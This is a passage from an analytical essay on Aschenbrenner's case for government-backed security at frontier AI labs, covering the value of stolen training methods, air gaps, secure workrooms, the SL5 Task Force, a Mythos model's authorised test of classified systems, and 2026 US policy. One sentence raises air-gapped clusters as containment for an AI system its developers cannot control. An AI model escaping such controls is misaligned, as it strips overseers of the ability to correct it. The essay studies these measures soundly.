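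How hard China would try to steal AI methods depends on how much it would gain. If methods improve at a rate equivalent to half an order of magnitude of computing power a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, a lead of *t* years is equivalent to having 10<sup>0.5*t*</sup> times as much computing power.

For each lead, the table also gives the cost of the extra computers a Chinese developer would need to get the same results with its own older methods as with the stolen ones, assuming it has a $10 billion computing cluster.

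| Lead in methods | Factor in computing power | Extra computers that the theft replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | $8 billion |
| 1 year | 3.2 | $22 billion |
| 2 years | 10 | $90 billion |
| 4 years | 100 | $990 billion |

Aschenbrenner's claimed factor of 10 to 100 therefore requires a lead of two to four years. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, but in 2026 Chinese models were only about four to seven months behind. If American labs were also seven months ahead in methods, that lead gave them a factor of only about 2. Aschenbrenner could reply that better security would have made the lead larger.

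He also writes that the secrets will be worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to the Chinese Communist Party, assuming gains of 100 times or more and clusters that cost tens or hundreds of billions. For the secrets to be worth $200 billion, China would need a cluster worth about $22 billion if the lead is two years, or about $260 billion if it is six months.

Even the smallest value in the table would justify a serious attempt at theft. A 1 percent chance of gaining $8 billion is worth $80 million, eight times the most RAND expects a standard state operation to cost. A top-priority operation costing $1 billion would need about a 13 percent chance of success to pay for itself. China therefore has enough reason to try even if the secrets are worth only a factor of two, so the third step of the essay's inference doesn't depend on the factor being 10 or 100.

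However, these values are upper limits, because they assume that the thief gets every method in which the lab is ahead and can use them all at once. They also leave out the consequences of getting caught, such as new sanctions, and what China could learn more cheaply from published papers or distillation. The gain from a single theft also fades, because the lab keeps improving its methods and the thief would have discovered some of the old ones anyway, so China would need continuing access to keep up for years.

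Aschenbrenner thinks the trend leaves out the most valuable secrets. If a lab runs out of training data and even a far larger cluster cannot produce a better model, computing power cannot replace a method for getting past this "data wall", and a factor of 10 or 100 understates the method's value. He compares such a method to self-play, which AlphaGo used to improve at Go by playing against itself.

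Aschenbrenner gives a historical example from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. In Germany, Walther Bothe concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. If he is right, Fermi's result would have helped the Germans more than additional equipment. Some historians give Bothe's measurement less weight, because German scientists suspected impurities in the graphite and thought heavy water would be cheaper.

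Kannegieter replied in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner had shown no solution to the data wall, only faith that researchers would find one. He also quoted Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying that the company's internal models were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, which suggested there was little to steal. Six weeks later OpenAI previewed o1, so Aschenbrenner was right that an important new method was coming. But DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, so the secret did not give OpenAI a lead of years.

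Another objection is that China has the researchers to make such discoveries itself. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. It cites these figures as reason to doubt that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation. Harris and Harris, who are far more worried about spying, also call Chinese labs genuine contenders "even absent espionage".

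The number of papers is a rough guide at best, since the leading American labs have stopped publishing their most important methods. A country with many good researchers can make better use of a stolen idea, but it is also more likely to find the idea on its own, which shortens the time any one secret can keep China behind.

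## The case for government-level security

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes tightening security in two stages to keep the labs ahead of Chinese spying as it intensifies. In the first stage, the labs would adopt ordinary good practice, like that of secretive hedge funds or Google's protection of customer data. He thinks companies could reach that standard alone. The second stage is for when China understands what AGI is worth. He expects it would then spend billions of dollars, assign thousands of people and perhaps send special forces. Protection against this, he writes, will "only be possible with government help".

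He does not want to wait until then. He thinks the government will eventually find the situation unbearable and impose a crackdown, and that a sudden crackdown would slow research far more than a gradual one.

The first stage is no longer very controversial. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported stricter vetting and tighter network controls since 2024, though neither has shown how complete these measures are. The second stage is harder to argue for.

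### What the second stage involves

Aschenbrenner admits that he has no security clearance, so he presents his list as only a partial account of the requirements and refers readers to RAND's 2024 report for more. The table also shows which parts a company could manage without the government.

| Measure | Threat it addresses | What a company can do alone | What needs the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped data centres, guarded like military bases | Hackers copying weights over a network; intruders on site | Disconnect the network; hire guards | Defence against a foreign armed raid |
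| Secure workrooms for all researchers | Hidden microphones; phones; overheard conversations | Build and search such rooms | Official approval for classified work |
| Clearances, integrity tests and constant monitoring | Spies who get hired; staff under foreign pressure | Background checks; monitoring at work | Checks against intelligence files; most lie-detector tests |
| Approval by several people before any code runs | One dishonest employee; one hijacked account | All of it | Nothing |
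| Strict limits on outside software | Malicious updates | All of it | Nothing |
| Hardware encryption and scrutiny of suppliers | Tampered chips; weights copied from a chip's memory | Much of it, with the chip makers | Secret intelligence about tampering |
| Constant break-in tests by the NSA | Flaws that private testers miss | Hire private testers | The NSA's people and methods |

The secure workroom, which the US government calls a SCIF, is built to keep conversations and electronic signals from escaping. It would help against the kind of bugging that prosecutors allege at OpenAI.

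Requiring approval from several people is inexpensive and needs no new law, but it works only if the approvers pay attention. Suppose one engineer in 1,000 works for a foreign service. If a second engineer, chosen at random, must approve every program, the chance that both are spies is about one in a million. But a busy colleague may approve code without reading it closely. If honest reviewers miss hidden malicious code 20 percent of the time, a spy working alone will succeed that often.

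The air gap conflicts most directly with a lab's business, because a service like ChatGPT cannot run behind one. Aschenbrenner wants the same protection for the computers that answer users' questions as for those that train models, since both hold the weights and the computers answering questions will probably be a much larger group. He worries that people underrate the risk to them. A lab could keep its most capable model offline for research and sell a weaker one, but it would lose revenue from its best product.

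Legal powers matter most for controlling staff. Federal law stops most private employers from using lie detectors, and a lab in California cannot enforce a contract barring a researcher from joining a rival. Imposing the "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" that Aschenbrenner calls for would therefore probably require a new law or a government contract.

He also wants to be able to threaten leakers with prison. Stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime, as the Ding case showed, but prosecutors must prove the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner. A researcher who chats about a training method at a party has probably not committed that crime. If the government had classified the method, the same conversation could be a crime. But the government can normally classify only information it owns, produces or controls, so either a lab's private research would have to come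 under some kind of government contract or the rules would have to change.

### Why a lab alone may do too little

Aschenbrenner blames weak security on competition. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown to improve its security bears the whole delay itself, even though keeping China behind benefits the whole country, including rivals that did not slow down. The benefit may also be small unless the rivals improve their security too, because leading labs use many of the same methods and a thief can steal them from the least secure lab.

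Labs have a commercial reason to keep secrets, since a leak helps their American competitors too. Competition should therefore lead them to spend too little on security, but not nothing. The shortfall should be largest for defences that only matter against a state, because American competitors are unlikely to plant spies in data centres.

Aschenbrenner thinks strict security is an easy choice for the country as a whole. He argues that it would slow research to 90 percent of its speed but keep that progress as an advantage over China, whereas without it the country would have no advantage, "with everything instantly stolen". This comparison assumes that theft is certain without the measures and that the measures always work.

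Whether the measures are worthwhile depends heavily on those assumptions, as a simple model shows. Suppose the chance that China steals the entire advantage is *p* without the measures and *q* with them. The share of the advantage that the country keeps is then, on average, 1 − *p* without the measures and 0.9 × (1 − *q*) with them. The measures are worthwhile if *q* is below 1 − (1 − *p*)/0.9.

| Chance of theft without the measures | Level it must fall below if research slows by 10% | Level it must fall below if research slows by 30% |
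|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 86% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% |
| 20% | 11% | Not worthwhile even if security is perfect |
| 10% | Perfect security only breaks even | Not worthwhile even if security is perfect |

Even weak measures are worth a 10 percent slowdown if theft is nearly certain, but if theft is unlikely, they have to be effective and cause little slowdown. Nobody has published a good estimate of *p* for a particular lab, and the full second stage might well cause a slowdown of more than 10 percent.

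Relying on the 90 percent figure also confuses speed with lead. If American labs work at 90 percent of their old pace and Chinese developers keep theirs, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year. A two-year lead would last 20 years. A lead of four to seven months, roughly what American models had in 2026, would last about three to six years, but a 30 percent slowdown would erase it in 13 to 23 months. A 10 percent slowdown therefore looks acceptable if AGI is as close as Aschenbrenner thinks, but a 30 percent slowdown might not be.

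Underinvestment is a good argument for a rule that binds every lab, but such a rule doesn't require a government project. Private companies run American nuclear power plants under federal security rules. The plants have their own armed guards, and federal inspectors test their defenses with mock attacks. Congress could regulate frontier labs similarly.

### The government's own security record

Aschenbrenner concedes that the government "does not have a perfect track record", but thinks only it has the infrastructure and skills to protect secrets of this importance. His own list of hacks includes the theft of about 22 million security-clearance files from the federal Office of Personnel Management, which US officials blamed on China.

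That office was a civilian personnel agency with poor defences, so the theft is weak evidence of how well the government guards its classified networks. But it is relevant to vetting, because applicants for a clearance have to disclose debts, foreign contacts, relatives and past drug use. If the government collected the same information on every researcher at a frontier lab and then lost it, China would know whom to approach and how to put pressure on them.

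Intruders also got into an unclassified system used by American intelligence agencies in November 2026. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach and another said it had not affected classified systems.

A statement by Senator Mark Warner seemed to show that classified systems were weak too. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, he said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command, as his source. Warner was arguing for compulsory tests of powerful models before release, so he had a reason to pick a dramatic example.

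The claim became narrower when officials and journalists examined it. An unnamed US official quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had jointly tested highly secure government systems. The official said Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

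Social media users turned Warner's words into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in the Economist, then wrote that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood Rudd, who had used the phrase about hours and weeks to describe an authorised test of internal networks.

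The testers presumably began with some access to the networks, since classified systems are cut off from the public internet. A Chinese hacker would first have to gain that access. The episode is good evidence that classified systems contain flaws an AI model can find quickly, but not that an outsider could steal from them in hours. It also supports Aschenbrenner's proposal that the NSA test the labs' security, since the government learned of these flaws through that kind of testing.

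Clearances reduce the risk from insiders, but people who held them have caused some of the government's worst losses of secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom British security had cleared, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos, the laboratory Aschenbrenner uses as a comparison for AI labs. Edward Snowden copied a huge number of NSA documents as a contractor in 2013.

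Government security is fairly judged against that of private companies, whose record against states is also poor. Aschenbrenner mentions that Russian hackers stole emails from Microsoft's executives and from government customers whose mail Microsoft hosted. A government project would probably still depend on such companies. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, points out in *What Trump's national security AI memo gets right and leaves unresolved* that American security agencies use AI models and computing infrastructure that they neither built nor own.

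The government has a real but narrow advantage over the labs. The NSA knows how states attack networks because it attacks them itself, and some agencies have decades of experience with isolated networks. But not every agency has that experience, and few officials have had to secure a huge cluster of AI chips that hundreds of researchers use every day.

### Research speed and foreign staff

Lisa Thiergart wants American labs to be able to reach SL5, but thinks some standard government methods would not work for them. In her 2025 talk *Security*, she called the clearance process too slow for the AI industry. She also thought the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and few frontier engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

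Citizenship is a bigger obstacle. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, but Thiergart said an extremely high proportion of the labs' technical staff are foreign and some may be irreplaceable. A strict citizenship rule could drive away the people whose knowledge it was meant to protect. Thiergart would accept anyone who wants to be on "Team USA" and can pass a new kind of check, though nobody has designed that check yet.

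Aschenbrenner's main reply is that only dozens of people need to know the details of each breakthrough, so a lab could apply the harshest controls only to them. That would limit the damage, but these people are usually the most valuable researchers and have the most job offers. His proposal that all research staff work in SCIFs would also restrict far more people than this reply suggests.

### Who would control a protected project

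Government protection could easily become government control. The agency that grants clearances would also decide who may work on the most capable models. Secrecy would make that power harder to check, because fewer people would know what a model could do or how officials were using it.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project. She notes that the president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct scarce supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By taking most of the available computing power, the government could in effect stop other companies from training frontier models without formally nationalising them. Whether the law allows this is disputed, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

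She takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. Based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, she recommends a board of technical experts whose decisions would be legally binding, with power to approve or block the training of new models. Staff would have a protected way to dissent, and both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. She also wants the project to prepare for the theft of model weights and for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

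These safeguards would help only if Congress created them before the project became too important to interrupt. A board may also find it hard to refuse the people it oversees if it relies on them for classified briefings.

Some evidence suggests that the government already exercises informal control over frontier models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government has handled the encryption problem well.

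The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it protects American communications but breaks into foreign ones. Many cryptographers believe that it deliberately weakened an encryption standard in the 2000s. A lab that invited the agency to test its systems would be revealing its weaknesses to an organisation that collects such information. That is a reason for clear legal limits on what the NSA may keep from such tests, but a lab that wants protection from the best attackers has few alternatives.

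### Whether the framing feeds the race

Some critics in the AI safety community object to Aschenbrenner's whole approach. They draw on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers responded to threats such as nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. Sears found that governments tended to fail when they treated a danger to everyone as a contest between nations. After 1945, for example, the great powers chose a nuclear arms race over international control of atomic energy.

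The critics expect the same with AGI. A government that believes its survival depends on building it first will race even if its rival is far behind, as American leaders did in the late 1950s over a "missile gap" that did not exist. It will also find it hard to stop. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of a year or two so the United States can slow down when safety requires it, but officials who have spent years calling second place a catastrophe may never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

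His proposed security measures could also provoke the all-out espionage they are supposed to stop. He is relieved that the Chinese Communist Party has not yet grasped how much AGI matters, but if the United States moved its AI researchers into SCIFs and put soldiers around the data centres, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to conclude that AGI is decisive.

Aschenbrenner would answer that China will recognize AI's importance anyway, and that labs need years to prepare. He also has reasons for security that don't depend on beating China. A terrorist group or a rogue state could remove the safeguards from a stolen model, and an air-gapped cluster might help contain an AI system that its developers cannot control. An international agreement to slow down would also be hard to keep if anyone could steal the most capable models and continue developing them.

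Even his critics accept that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights are useful, though they would rather pursue them through ordinary regulation than as emergency measures. Much of the second stage could be justified even if their criticism is right, because a two-person approval rule works the same way whether its purpose is to beat China or to stop a criminal. Their objection is much stronger against a secret national project whose main goal is to win.

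### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to develop the strictest protection, SL5, without putting the government in charge. It wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. About 100 people from the labs, government and data-centre companies take part in its technical work.

The SL5 Task Force's *Security architecture* describes an air-gapped network that keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", which contain as little software as possible and run only specifically approved programs. Each enclave's bandwidth is physically limited in case every other defence fails. Data exchanged between secure sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw or hidden back door in one device would not be enough to expose the traffic.

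Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, which makes it hard to train one model across several sites. The designers' speculative solution is for the sites to synchronise their work once a day by exchanging encrypted disks. One site's daily update would fit on a single disk, even for a trillion-parameter model. The main obstacle is the delay, because ordinary training synchronises the chips thousands of times a day.

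The SL5 Task Force's *Open questions* lists other unsolved problems. Chips that meet the hardware requirements may not be available in time, and the designers do not yet know whether commercial-grade encryption is enough or they need the kind the NSA certifies for classified information. Thiergart has also asked whether a lab at SL5 could still offer its models to users.

The project still relies on government support. Thiergart thinks SL4 is possible without close coordination between industry and government, but SL5 is not. She suggests that intelligence agencies test the labs' defences, and that the government reward good security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Such rewards would reduce each lab's security costs and so weaken the incentive to underinvest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

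This approach avoids some of the worst risks of a government takeover, since the labs would keep control of their research and several companies would stay independent. But it is voluntary, so a lab can opt out if it decides SL5 is too expensive. The target date is also later than 2027, when Aschenbrenner thought AGI might arrive. Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late.

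### What governments had done by December 2026

Most government action on AI in 2026 concerned who could use a model and when a company could release it, and much less concerned how labs protect their weights and secrets. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 require companies to describe or adopt some protections, but neither clearly requires security against nation-state attackers.

The main American security measure was a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. He told national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to help protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). HiddenLayer's *NSPM-11 elevates AI security from best practice to national security requirement* notes that the memorandum also covers distillation.

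The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions new high-security computing facilities for running future AI systems. These resemble Aschenbrenner's fortified data centres, but the document lists them under the government's own capabilities, so they may do little to protect the clusters where labs train their models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) instructs cabinet secretaries and agency heads, so a private lab that neglected its own security would not be violating the memorandum.

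Protection can come with government control. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the same memorandum also requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling or changing an AI system that the military depends on.

The closest thing to Aschenbrenner's second stage came in late 2026, though it involved codebreaking rather than AI methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

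The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The government was thus asking the labs to compartmentalise findings that, like training methods, someone could memorise and take out of a lab.

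In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography and had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They did not mention the NSA's request or announce a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether every lab had stopped.

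The companies also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Secrecy has the same limit for AI methods, since DeepSeek apparently worked out the core of its reasoning method without stealing it. Secrecy can still give defenders time to repair a weakness. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the two companies plan to move their own systems to safer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

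The NSA asked AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research, but there is no public sign that it had the legal power to make them comply. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that the agency is considering tighter restrictions. For now, the labs "secure and police themselves", in VandeHei's words, and outsiders cannot check how many lab employees can read the findings.
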